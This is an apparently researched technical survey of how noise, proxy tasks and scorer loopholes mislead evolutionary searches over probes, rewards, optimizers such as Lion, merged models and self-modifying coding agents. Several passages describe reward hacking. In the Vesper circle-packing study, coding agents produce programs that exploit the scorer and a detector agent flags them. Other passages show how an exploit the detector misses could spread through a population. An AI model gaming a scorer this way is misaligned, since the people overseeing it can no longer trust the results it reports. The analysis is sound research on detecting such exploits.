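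The search did find better probes. In the final comparison, the test error was 3.53% for the attention probe, 2.87% for an evolved design from early in the run and 2.53% for one from the end. Luck plausibly explains the rest of the apparent gain, but Kramár and colleagues don't report re-testing the early leaders on new seeds, which would measure its effect directly. The test data also deliberately came from different sources, and the final comparison used other weights and more training data. These differences may account for some of the shortfall.

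As a remedy, they trained each program with several seeds during scoring. Averaging r seeds divides the standard error by √r, so four seeds halve the false gain but require four times as much training. To decide whether this was worth the extra compute, they simulated a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement error.

Whether a lucky seed counts as an error depends on whether people keep the trained weights or only the design. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their final designs with 100 seeds and kept the trained probe with the lowest validation loss. A good seed is a real advantage in that case because its weights are used. Compared with the median seed, this choice reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, though the median reduction was only 0.003. But anyone who retrains an evolved design with a new seed loses that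 advantage.

### Fresh seeds in a search over rewards

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for an intrinsic reward, which a learning agent gets on top of the reward for finishing its task. The agents had to open doors and fetch objects in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward modelled four needs, which the agent met by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or operating a door or box. Twelve numbers set how much each need mattered, how far one event satisfied it, and how fast it grew back.

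Metoyer scored each candidate by training six agents with it, three on each of two tasks, and averaging their success rates over training. CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the size and shape of its noise, and a random search each tried 120 candidates. Metoyer then evaluated the top three from each method on ten new seeds per task.

| Finalist | Search score | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
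| CMA-ES, no. 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, no. 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, no. 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, no. 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, no. 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, no. 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The scores of all the CMA-ES finalists fell and those of all the random-search finalists rose, which reversed the order of the two groups. Metoyer says the falls fit a winner's curse, but labels this reading exploratory and adds that a winner's curse alone doesn't predict the rises. The random-search finalists were the top three of 120, so they should have been lucky too. The formula predicts that their scores would also fall, but by less, because CMA-ES concentrates on variations of its early winners, which makes var(c) small among its later candidates, while random search draws from the whole range.

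The choice of seeds is a rival explanation. All ten candidates in a CMA-ES generation shared the same seeds, and the seeds changed between generations, so a generation with easy seeds could supply several finalists. If the numbers follow the order of the search, finalists 92 and 94 came from the same generation. Metoyer didn't test this explanation. Differences between processors also added noise.

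In the final evaluation, Metoyer gave 20 more seeds per task to the best re-tested finalist from each method, numbers 113 and 57. Averaged over the two tasks, number 113 scored 0.593, almost the same as in the re-test. Number 57 scored 0.581, below both of its earlier scores. So number 113's original score of 0.692 looks about 0.1 too high. Number 57's rise in the re-test may have been luck, since Metoyer picked it as the best of three on that re-test.

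More seeds can only correct errors that vary between seeds. Metoyer also retrained agents with number 113 in a world with a shortcut absent from the search, a free action that satisfied all four needs at once. Agents received intrinsic reward for each drop in unmet need, so an agent that took this action on its first step received the maximum intrinsic reward possible in an episode without opening anything.

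Average success over training on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 averaged by agents with no intrinsic reward. The number of agents that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Late in training, the agents used the shortcut on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen actions at random, so the drop in success is stronger evidence of harm than how often they used the shortcut. None of the runs in the search included the shortcut, so repeating them more times could not have revealed the problem.

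### More candidates or more repeats

Retraining a candidate takes as much computing as testing a new one. In 2022, Dushatskiy and colleagues compared these two uses of computing in a search for networks that outline organs in medical scans. They scored each candidate by its average over 1, 5 or 15 training runs and kept the total number of runs equal. They then retrained the best networks 15 times each, with new seeds and new splits of the data. The results below are for one of their search algorithms on prostate scans, where a score of 1 means perfect overlap with an expert's outline.

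| Total trainings | Trainings per candidate | Candidates | Search score | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1 | 375 | 0.763 | 0.712 |
| 375 | 5 | 75 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 375 | 15 | 25 | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.777 | 0.719 |
| 3,000 | 5 | 600 | 0.728 | 0.722 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 200 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

With the small budget, 15 repeats left room for too few candidates. With the large budget, five repeats did best, but only by 0.003. The number of repeats affected the search score far more, since training each candidate only once overstated the winners' scores by 0.058. Some of that gap is lasting error, because the single-training searches used the same split of the scans throughout each run.

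Dushatskiy and colleagues also took two networks whose true scores differed by about 0.01 and compared them 30 times. They ranked the two correctly in 17 comparisons (57%) when they trained each network once, in 21 (70%) with five trainings each, and in 29 (97%) with fifteen.

The winner's-curse formula gives a rough guide to the best split. Suppose a search is limited to 20,000 answers in total and, as in the earlier example, the candidates' true accuracies vary by 1 point and each candidate gets separate questions.

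| Candidates | Questions each | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 200 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The real lead is largest with about a dozen candidates, but the apparent lead keeps growing as the tests get worse. Anyone who chose the split by its top score would therefore pick the worst row. The best split depends on how much the candidates differ. If their true accuracies varied by 5 points instead of 1, the real lead would be 10.2 points with 100 candidates and 8.9 with 20.

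These figures cover a single round of selection. Over many generations, smaller tests also allow more rounds of improvement. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an evolutionary prompt optimiser, with validation sets of 16 and 256 questions on the same total budget. On a question-classification task, GEPA collected 91 programs with the small set and 9 with the large one, but the real gains were almost the same, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. With the small set, which GEPA reused throughout, the validation scores overstated the gain by 26.5 points. In simpler searches that tried the same number of candidates with each set, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 13.7 points on this task with 16 questions and 24.2 with 256.

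Theory doesn't give a universal number of repeats either. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018), Qian, Bian and colleagues proved that for a simple evolutionary algorithm on an artificial problem, more repeats can cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, but still more can make it exponential again. In other examples, a population of parents or offspring succeeded where no fixed number of repeats did. In experiments with an evolution strategy in *Noisy Optimization* (2014), 12 repeats gave the best median result and 20 gave the best mean, because a few runs with fewer repeats failed badly.

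A budget can also be split across several independent runs of the whole search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search methods 40 times each on five tasks. On a scheduling task with a budget of about 800 proposals, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22. On a second task, each evaluation drew a random workload, so they rescored each run's best program to remove the luck. Rescoring couldn't fix a loophole in the scorer, which never checked that a schedule included all 100 transactions. Two of one method's 40 runs exploited this, and that method's best program scheduled a single transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

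For ordinary noise, a practical compromise is to test every candidate briefly and retest only the leaders. With the same 20,000 answers, a search could give 100 candidates 100 questions each, then give the top ten 1,000 new questions each. Those ten would average about 0.3 points above the mean, and picking the best of them on the new questions would add about 0.8. The total of 1.1 is slightly better than any single-stage split. Such and colleagues did something similar with their Atari networks, testing each generation's top ten on 30 more episodes.

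The winner's second score is still a little too high because it was also used to choose the winner, so the reported score should come from a third set of trials. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each 16-question search on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth as much compute as the search. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They estimate that confirming a gain of only a few points would take a few hundred unused questions.

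## Replacing the real task with a cheaper one

Retesting the leaders reduces the effect of luck, but for many searches even one trial of the real task per candidate takes too much compute. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. They wanted a rule for models that take days to train on 512 of Google's TPU chips, but each run of their search had to score 20,000 to 30,000 rules. So they scored each rule on a tiny model that a single older chip could train within 20 minutes.

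Most searches over neural networks make some substitution like this, and it changes the kind of error in the fitness score. A rule that suits tiny models better than large ones keeps that advantage in every generation and passes it on to its descendants, whereas a lucky seed helps only until the network is retrained. The rule's advantage is part of b in the equation f = c + b + e, so averaging over more seeds doesn't remove it, and later mutations can add to it.

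### What each saving leaves out

Testing candidates with a small model or a short training run favours those that do well at a small scale or early in training. A network that learns fast for the first hour may end up behind one that starts slowly. When Chen and colleagues reduced the data in their proxy task, the search became more likely to find rules with better regularization, which is protection against memorising the training examples. This protection improves scores much more on a small dataset than on a large one.

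Sharing weights between candidates saves even more computation, because the program doesn't train each candidate separately. Researchers first train a supernet, a single large network that contains every architecture in the search space. To score an architecture, the program copies the weights of its parts from the supernet and measures its accuracy without further training. Den Ottelander, Dushatskiy and colleagues (2020) scored 208,537 image classifiers this way in *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search*. Each classifier had 14 positions, each filled by one of two kinds of convolution block (a standard image-processing unit) or an empty placeholder. To train the supernet, the program picked one option per position for each batch of images and trained only those blocks.

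Each block therefore has to work with many different neighbours, and an architecture's score depends partly on how well the resulting compromise in the shared weights suits it. If all three options are equally likely, only about one batch in 300 trains a network with real blocks in all 14 positions (a probability of (2/3)¹⁴), while about three-quarters train networks with three to six placeholders. The shared weights may fit networks of roughly that depth best, and this bias would be the same in every generation.

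The scores that take the least compute involve no training. The program gives a network random weights, passes some data through it and calculates a number that should predict how well the network would learn. One such number is the sum of the sizes of the gradients for all the weights. This sum tends to grow with the number of weights, so a search that maximises it may simply build larger and larger networks. The score could still predict accuracy well in a test on randomly drawn architectures, because larger networks are often more accurate. A quick control is to rank the same architectures by their number of weights. If this ranking does just as well, the training-free score adds nothing. A score that passes this control still needs to be tested on evolved networks, because a search pushes it to values that random networks rarely reach.

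For prompts, merged models and agents, the main saving is a small fixed set of test questions, which the search can then fit.

### High rank agreement, wrong winner

Selection uses only the order of the candidates, so people often judge a cheap score by how well it reproduces the order on the real task. A common measure is Kendall's tau, which compares the candidates two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

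Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a low-compute score ranks five candidates A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. Here are two possible true orders.

| True order | Pairs that agree | Kendall's tau | True rank of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B E D | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | First |
| B C A D E | 8 of 10 | 0.6 | Third |

Tau is the same in both cases, but the proxy score picks the best candidate in the first and the third best in the second. The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose a score ranks 100 candidates perfectly except that it reverses the top ten. Only 45 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0.98, but the candidate ranked first is actually the tenth best.

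Most pairs in such a test compare a good candidate with a poor one, and these are easy to rank. Late in a search, nearly all the candidates are good and similar, so only agreement among the best ones matters.

A limit on the size of the error gives a firmer guarantee. If the proxy score is never more than ε points from the true score, the winner's true score is at most 2ε below the best available. The gap reaches 2ε when the winner's proxy score is ε too high and the best candidate's is ε too low. The limit has to hold for every candidate the search can reach. An average error of ε on a sample of ordinary candidates isn't enough, because selection favours candidates whose proxy scores are too high.

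A more useful check is to run all the finalists from an actual search on the real task. The performance lost by choosing among them with the substitute task is the difference between the best real-task score and the real-task score of the finalist that did best on the substitute.

### Validation and test accuracy in architecture search

Den Ottelander and colleagues split their images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They saved the validation and test accuracy of all 208,537 networks, so they could run a search by looking up results. The searches used only the validation accuracy.

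They ran four search methods 30 times each on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, looking for networks that were accurate but needed little computation. Two were evolutionary. NSGA-II is a standard algorithm, and MO-GOMEA is a more elaborate one that learns which positions in the architecture should change together. The third, local search, starts from a random architecture and visits the positions in random order, trying every option at each and keeping the best. The fourth was random search.

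On validation data, MO-GOMEA did best overall, and local search was second for about the first 700 evaluations. On test data, local search was ahead of both evolutionary algorithms from 100 to 18,000 evaluations. By 100,000 evaluations, the three did not differ significantly. Random search did worst on both.

Den Ottelander and colleagues attribute the change in order to overfitting. The search used the validation images to decide which networks to keep, though no network trained on them. The algorithms that were better at raising validation accuracy also fitted those images more closely. The researchers saw the same tendency in a space of about 104 billion architectures, where they trained each candidate for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) after copying the shared weights. The most accurate networks MO-GOMEA found in that space were less accurate on the test images. This second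 experiment is weaker evidence because it had only six runs per method.

The overfitting was probably small in absolute terms. The standard error with 10,000 images is 0.46 points at 70% accuracy, about the best any of these networks reached on the validation images. But the overfitting was still enough to change which search looked best. Den Ottelander and colleagues also suggest that finding the network with the highest validation accuracy may be a "considerable but pointless effort", so in a further comparison they measured how long each method took to get close to that accuracy.

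The saved test accuracies come from the same shared weights as the validation accuracies. If those weights overstate the accuracy of networks of a certain depth, they do so on both sets of images, and the proxy gap doesn't show it. The comparison therefore measures overfitting to the validation images but not the error from weight sharing. Training a few dozen finalists from scratch would measure that error with a fraction of the compute needed to train all 208,537.

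### Meta-overfitting in the search for Lion

The gap between proxy and target tasks was much wider in the 2023 optimizer search by Chen and colleagues, where the target tasks could be over 10,000 times larger. Each candidate was a short program built from more than 40 mathematical functions. The population began as 1,000 copies of AdamW, the usual optimizer for large models. At each step, the search drew two programs at random, mutated a copy of the better one and removed the oldest program in the population. For images, the proxy task was to train a three-layer network on a tenth of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. For language, it was to train a two-layer network on short pieces of text.

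To see whether progress carried over, Chen and colleagues also tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger. Results on both tasks improved at first, but then fitness kept rising while results on the larger task got worse, which they call meta-overfitting. It began about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, and the second run reached a better result on the larger task. Among 50 runs, half began to meta-overfit early, and a long tail began much later. Runs that began later tended to have better peak results on the larger task.

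A made-up example shows how this pattern can arise. Suppose that early in a search, 30 in every 1,000 mutations improve both the cheap and the real task by 1 point. Another 10 improve the cheap task by 1 point but make the real result half a point worse. The search accepts both kinds because they have the same effect on fitness. On average, an accepted mutation improves the real result by

(30 × 1 − 10 × 0.5) / 40 ≈ 0.6 points

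Later, the search has used up most of the general improvements, and only 2 in 1,000 mutations still help on both tasks. The average becomes

(2 × 1 − 10 × 0.5) / 12 = −0.25 points

Every accepted mutation still raises fitness by a full point.

Late onset of meta-overfitting goes with good results partly by definition. If the result on the larger task rises until meta-overfitting begins and then falls, it peaks at the onset, so a run with a later onset has had longer to improve. Late onset is therefore a sign that a run went well, but it doesn't explain why. Nobody can tell in advance which runs will have a late onset, so there is reason to run several and compare their peaks.

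Checking on a larger task takes a lot of computing. If a task 500 times larger needs 500 times as much computing, one check would take one chip about a week. A full search run used 100 chips for about three days, or about 300 chip-days, so 20 checks would increase the computing it needs by almost half.

Chen and colleagues used a funnel to limit the compute this required. They took programs with high fitness and tested them on a task that was, for example, 10 times larger than the small task used in the search. Only programs that beat the baseline there went on to a task 100 times larger. But a funnel can only remove candidates, so a rule that is mediocre on tiny models but excellent on large ones never reaches the second stage. In this example, even the largest stage is at least 100 times smaller than the biggest target tasks. Because the funnel's results are used to choose the winning program,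 the final evidence for that program has to come from other tasks.

The program that came through was longer than it needed to be. By the end of a typical run, about 70% of a program's statements had no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues removed these, along with an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality, and named the result Lion. It keeps a running average m of past gradients and combines it with the current gradient g:

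u = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

new θ = θ − η(sign(u) + wθ)

new m = β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The sign function turns each number into +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount η, apart from the effect of the decay term wθ, which pulls weights towards zero. By default, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99.

Lion was an improvement, but its gains varied. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 from 75.48% with AdamW to 77.44%. With strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, the gain was 0.65 points, and on the older ResNet-50 it was 0.11. Language models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a very large dataset, predicted text no better with Lion than with the existing optimizer, but they did slightly better on question-answering tests. Chen and colleagues, whose low-compute tasks used batches of 64 examples, think Lion probably has no advantage with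 smaller batches.

PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers found by an automated search in 2017, did worse than Lion. They scored 1.2 to 1.6 points below AdamW when Chen and colleagues used them to train two vision transformers on ImageNet. The funnel probably helped Lion avoid this, but testing that directly would require comparing Lion with the program that had the highest fitness on the proxy task.

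### Choosing a small set of questions

More recent searches apply the same economy to test questions. Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, presents a framework for evolving programs and prompts that tries to pick a small set of questions with nearly the same ranking as the full set. A language model first writes some deliberately varied prompts, and the program scores each of them on every question. It then builds the small set one question at a time, each time adding the question with the highest value of

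0.5R + 0.5A − 0.15C

R is the share of prompt pairs that the small set puts in the same order as the full set. A measures how much the prompts' scores differ on the chosen questions. C measures how closely the new question's results follow those of questions already in the set, so that the set doesn't fill up with near-duplicates.

This method did better than two alternatives at every cost level on a table of results for 24 prompts and 150 questions. In full searches on four prompt benchmarks, LEVI beat GEPA overall with less than half as many trials.

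The method has two weaknesses late in a search. First, R gives every pair of prompts equal weight, so a set of questions can score well by separating good starting prompts from bad ones, as in the example with 100 candidates. With only five starting prompts there are ten pairs, and many different sets of questions would order all ten correctly. Second, A is zero for a question that none of the starting prompts can solve, even though that question may later separate two strong prompts. Choosing the questions again halfway through the search, using the best prompts so far, would help with both weaknesses.

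A table of scores for 24 fixed prompts also can't show whether a search adapts to the chosen questions over many generations. Periodically scoring the leading candidate on the full set would show this, as the larger task did for Lion.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine on 50 tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their self-modifying coding agents in stages. On SWE-bench, each agent started with 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code went on to 50 more. An agent that solved over 40% of the 60 and was among the top two so far got 140 more. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, an agent had to solve over 40% of 10 tasks to reach a set of 50 chosen at random from the full benchmark.

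After the search, they ran the first agent and the winner on the whole of Polyglot.

| Agent | 50 search tasks | Full benchmark | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 14.0% | 14.2% | +0.2 |
| Evolved winner | 38.0% | 30.7% | −7.3 |

The gain was 24.0 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark, about two-thirds as large. The winner scored lower on the full benchmark but the first agent didn't, as selection would produce, since only the winner was chosen for its score.

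The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so its score understates the gap between tasks the search used and tasks it didn't. The winner solved 30.7% of Polyglot's 225 tasks, or 69. If it solved the same 19 search tasks again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%, which is 9.4 points below its 38% on the search tasks.

These figures are still weak evidence of overfitting. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so a random set of 50 tasks could easily differ this much from the full benchmark without any selection. The figures also come from only one winner.

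Luck in the first stage may have raised some agents' scores. Suppose an agent can solve 30% of such tasks. It would pass the first stage about 15% of the time, and in those cases it would have solved an average of 5.4 of the 10 tasks instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues describe the set of 50 as an expansion of the 10. If the first 10 results count towards the total, the 2.4 extra tasks solved by luck would add nearly 5 percentage points to the agent's average score on the 50.

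Rerunning the winner on the same 50 tasks would help show why it scored higher on them. If it scored about 38% again, those tasks probably suit it, and its descendants would inherit the advantage. If it fell to about 30%, most of the difference was the winner's curse. The full-benchmark run included those 50 tasks, so its logs should already contain this second score.

The main SWE-bench result, a rise from 20.0% to 50.0%, comes from tasks that the search used. Zhang and colleagues also tested their winners with other models and on other benchmarks, but those tests measure something broader than overfitting to the chosen SWE-bench tasks.

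### Fitting merged models to a benchmark

Evolutionary merging can overfit the questions used to compute fitness, even when the search has only ten mixing coefficients to adjust. In EvoGM, most of the fitness gain on MMLU-Pro disappeared on the test questions. Each set of coefficients changes the whole model a little and flips the answers to some borderline questions, so a search that tries many merges can find one that happens to answer more of the borderline fitness questions correctly.

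After each round, EvoGM takes the ten merges that scored best on the validation questions as its new specialists and mixes them in the next round. From the second round on, every candidate is therefore made from models already selected on the same questions.

Jiang and colleagues used 200 validation questions and 1,000 separate test questions for most benchmarks. They also ran Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary merging method, which uses CMA-ES, on the same ten specialists. The table shows each method's improvement over the base model in percentage points.

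| Benchmark | EvoGM, validation | EvoGM, test | Akiba method, validation | Akiba method, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.0 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15.8 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 2.0 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| GSM8K | 24.0 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 18.8 |
| NLGraph | 26.0 | 25.3 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.0 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| AbstainQA | 4.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 | −2.6 |
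| Average | 11.8 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |

On average, about four-fifths of the validation gain carried over to the test for both methods, which is more than the MMLU-Pro results alone would suggest. The large gains, on mathematics (GSM8K) and graph problems (NLGraph), carried over almost entirely. But on MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, where merging offered little real improvement, most of EvoGM's validation gain was error, and less than a quarter of it carried over.

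Single rows are unreliable because a score from 200 questions can have a standard error of about 3.5 points. On Knowledge Crosswords, the test gain is larger than the validation gain for both methods, probably because the base model did unusually well on those validation questions. Scores from only the start and end of a search also can't show whether the test score peaked in between. Checking for meta-overfitting in merging would require testing each round's top-scoring model on questions the search never uses.

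#### Estimating the score from a few answers

Scoring each merge on hundreds of questions is slow, since a language model has to write out every answer. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes MERGE³, an evolutionary merging method that cuts the cost of evaluation by up to 50 times. It relies on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. In a common version of the theory, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

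P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(s − d)))

Here s is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once a and d are known for every question, a few answers are enough to estimate s, and the formula then predicts the model's accuracy on all the questions it hasn't answered.

The prediction assumes that questions that were hard for the models used to estimate a and d are also hard for a merged model. If a merged model does well for some other reason on the few questions it is tested on, the formula also raises its predicted accuracy on all the rest. In the simplest case, with 20 questions standing in for 1,000, one extra correct answer adds about 5 percentage points to the estimated accuracy.

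Crisostomi reports that MERGE³ preserves solution quality, and checks the estimates by their error and their rank correlation with true performance. These checks are useful, but the problem with Kendall's tau applies here, because an estimate can rank most models correctly and still get the leaders wrong. A stronger test would plot the estimated and true accuracy of the leading merge in each generation.

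#### Abilities outside the benchmark

Held-out questions from the same benchmark can't reveal damage to abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. The coefficients multiply changes to the entire model, so a merge chosen for its performance in mathematics also changes how the model writes, follows instructions and handles questions it can't answer. EvoGM allows coefficients from −1 to 1, and a negative coefficient subtracts a specialist's learned changes from the base model. This doesn't lower fitness if the benchmark doesn't need those changes.

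Results for other ways of combining skills suggest that this risk is real. When Jiang and colleagues used multi-task learning to train one model on several skills, its score on the GSM8K mathematics test rose from 0.155 to 0.188, but its score on AbstainQA, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it should, fell from 0.101 to 0.003. Models made with four simpler merging methods also scored below the base model on AbstainQA, at 0.028 to 0.060. A search that scored only mathematics would not penalize such a loss.

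Public rankings don't necessarily reveal this problem either. Song and Zheng note that merged models have ranked at the top of leaderboards such as the Open LLM Leaderboard. If a developer chose the coefficients using the leaderboard's own questions, a high rank adds little information beyond the fitness score. A better check is to run the base model, the specialists and the winning merge on a few tests unrelated to the search, and to reject a merge that loses a skill its users need.

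## Choosing parents and survivors: how a false score spreads

An inflated score does little harm until the search breeds from the candidate that received it or keeps that candidate over a better one. How far the error then spreads depends on whether children inherit it. In 1970, George Price published an equation for biological populations that separates the case where they do from the case where they don't.

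Take any trait that we can write as a number z, such as the length of a candidate's code, and let w be the number of children the candidate leaves. From one generation to the next, the population's average z changes by

Δz̄ = cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wδ]/w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of children, and δ is the average amount by which a candidate's children differ from it in z. The selection term, cov(w, z)/w̄, is positive whenever candidates with more z leave more children, whatever the reason. If candidates that use a loophole leave more children, the loophole spreads, and so does any unrelated bug those candidates share. The term with δ covers changes between parent and child, including those caused by mutation.

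The parts of a fitness score, f = c + b + e, behave differently in this equation. Children copy their parent's capability c and systematic error b, so δ is close to zero for both apart from mutation, and whatever selection adds stays in the population. The selection term for luck e is also positive, because lucky candidates leave more children. But each child gets a new score with an average luck of zero, so δ is −e on average, and the second term becomes −cov(w, e)/w̄, which cancels the selection term. Luck therefore doesn't accumulate over generations, but the systematic error from a loophole can.

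### Takeover in four generations

Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 uses a loophole and outscores all the others. To choose each parent, the program draws five candidates at random and takes the one with the highest score, a method called tournament selection. Children are exact copies of their parents.

A child is honest only if all five candidates in its parent's tournament were honest. If p is the share of candidates with the loophole, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁵, so the share in the next generation is on average

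p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

Starting from 1%, the share of candidates with the loophole rises to 4.9%, 22%, 72% and 99.8% over four generations. The Price equation gives the same increase for the first generation. The candidate with the loophole leaves 4.9 children on average and each candidate without it leaves 0.96, so the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × (4.90 − 0.96) = 0.039, which is the rise from 1% to 4.9%.

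Smaller tournaments slow the spread of a loophole through the population. The spread slows much more if the loophole raises scores so little that candidates using it win only 60% of their contests against candidates that don't.

| Generation | Tournaments of five | Tournaments of two | Tournaments of two, 60% wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 22% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
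| 3 | 72% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 15% | 2.1% |
| 8 | 100% | 92% | 4.2% |

When candidates with the loophole win 60% of their contests, the loophole takes 25 generations to reach half the population. Weaker selection also makes the loophole more likely to disappear early by chance. The original candidate leaves no children in 0.7% of searches with tournaments of five, 13% with tournaments of two, and 30% with the 60% win rate.

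The formula applies to any inherited advantage, so weaker selection slows the spread of real improvements as much as false ones. But it also gives people more time to notice a loophole before it takes over. Under either of the stronger schemes, someone who inspects the leading program every ten generations would find that the loophole had already spread to every candidate. Fixing the scorer isn't enough at that point, because all the candidates descend from one program and the other lineages have died out. Saving regular copies of the whole population, or using an archive that preserves weaker lineages, makes it possible to return to those other lineages.

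### Keeping flagged candidates out of the parent pool

A more selective remedy is to keep candidates that game the score from reproducing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) applies this remedy in Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs. After each program is scored, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

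Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of placing 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that they don't overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a total of about 2.636. Every search had a budget of 40 million tokens, and some let the agents consult a database of past attempts. When detection was off, the researchers discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best.

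| Model writing the programs | Database of past attempts | Programs flagged | Best score with detection | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Detection never produced a better packing, and in three of the four comparisons the packing was worse, so the scores don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that detection helped the stronger model. The checks used part of the token budget, so when the stronger model had no database, it tried 338 programs with detection and 452 without it. With two runs per condition, the small differences in score could also be due to chance.

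The searches without detection did surprisingly well. With the stronger model, their highest recorded scores were above 10 billion, and Vesper takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs by score. Its subpopulations hold at most five programs each, so if the top fifth is taken within a subpopulation, it is a single program. If that program were gamed, it would be the parent of most new programs there.

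One possible explanation is that the search had made most of its progress before any exploit spread. The stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget. A coding agent can also rewrite a program that games the score into a legitimate one, which can't happen when parents are copied exactly. A takeover by exploits would probably do more harm on a harder problem, where good solutions take many generations to build.

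The enormous scores didn't need an agent to detect them. A circle of radius r covers an area of πr², so the squares of the radii can add up to at most 1/π. For a fixed sum of squares, the sum of 26 radii is largest when they are all equal, which gives

r₁ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

A scorer that rejected anything above this limit would have kept those programs out of the parent pool without using any tokens. The limit wouldn't catch a subtler exploit, such as circles that overlap very slightly and score 2.65. No such exploit seems to have occurred in the runs without detection, since its score would have appeared as their best.

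Vesper also shows that a rule about parents can't prevent every exploit. The agent flagged 8–17% of the stronger model's programs even though no flagged program had been a parent. Some may descend from exploits that the agent missed, but the model must have invented others from scratch. These new exploits enter the Price equation through δ, which a ban on flagged parents doesn't affect.

Ishibashi and colleagues give no error rate for the detector, which ran on the weaker of their two models. Its misses matter more if they repeat from parent to child. With tournaments of five, a rare loophole spreads about fivefold per generation. If the detector caught more than 80% of the programs that use it, and each catch were independent, the number of such programs would change by a factor of less than 5 × 0.2 = 1 per generation, and the loophole would die out. But a detector is likely to classify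 a child the same way as its nearly identical parent. An exploit that it fails to recognise would then spread at the full rate, so the search selects for exploits that the detector misses.

### Survivors with a stored score

Luck cancels in the Price equation because every child gets a new score, but a survivor may not get one. If the program stores scores and never remeasures them, a lucky candidate keeps its inflated score for as long as it stays in the population.

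Suppose a candidate with a true accuracy of 50% once scored 62% on 100 random questions. Each challenger answers 100 new questions and replaces the candidate if it scores higher. The table shows how often challengers succeed when the old candidate keeps its stored score, and when it answers 100 new questions for every contest.

| Challenger's true accuracy | Wins against the stored 62% | Wins against a fresh score |
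|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.03% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 55% | 8% | 76% |

With the stored score, the search rejects a challenger that is really 5 points better more than nine times out of ten. Re-scoring the survivor mostly fixes this, but it lets in a challenger that is 5 points worse almost a quarter of the time, because the lucky stored score had also kept out bad challengers. Using more questions reduces both errors. With 1,000 new questions for each side, the better challenger would win 99% of the time and the worse one 1%. The search can also average a survivor's new test scores with its earlier ones. After ten tests of equal size, the original 12 points of luck would add only 1.2 points to the average.

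In 2019, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google popularized a different rule in a search for image-classifying networks. At each step, their program drew a random sample of the population, mutated a copy of the best candidate in the sample, and removed the oldest candidate in the population, however good it was. An architecture could last only through its descendants, and the program trained each of those from scratch, so the architecture had to do well many times to persist.

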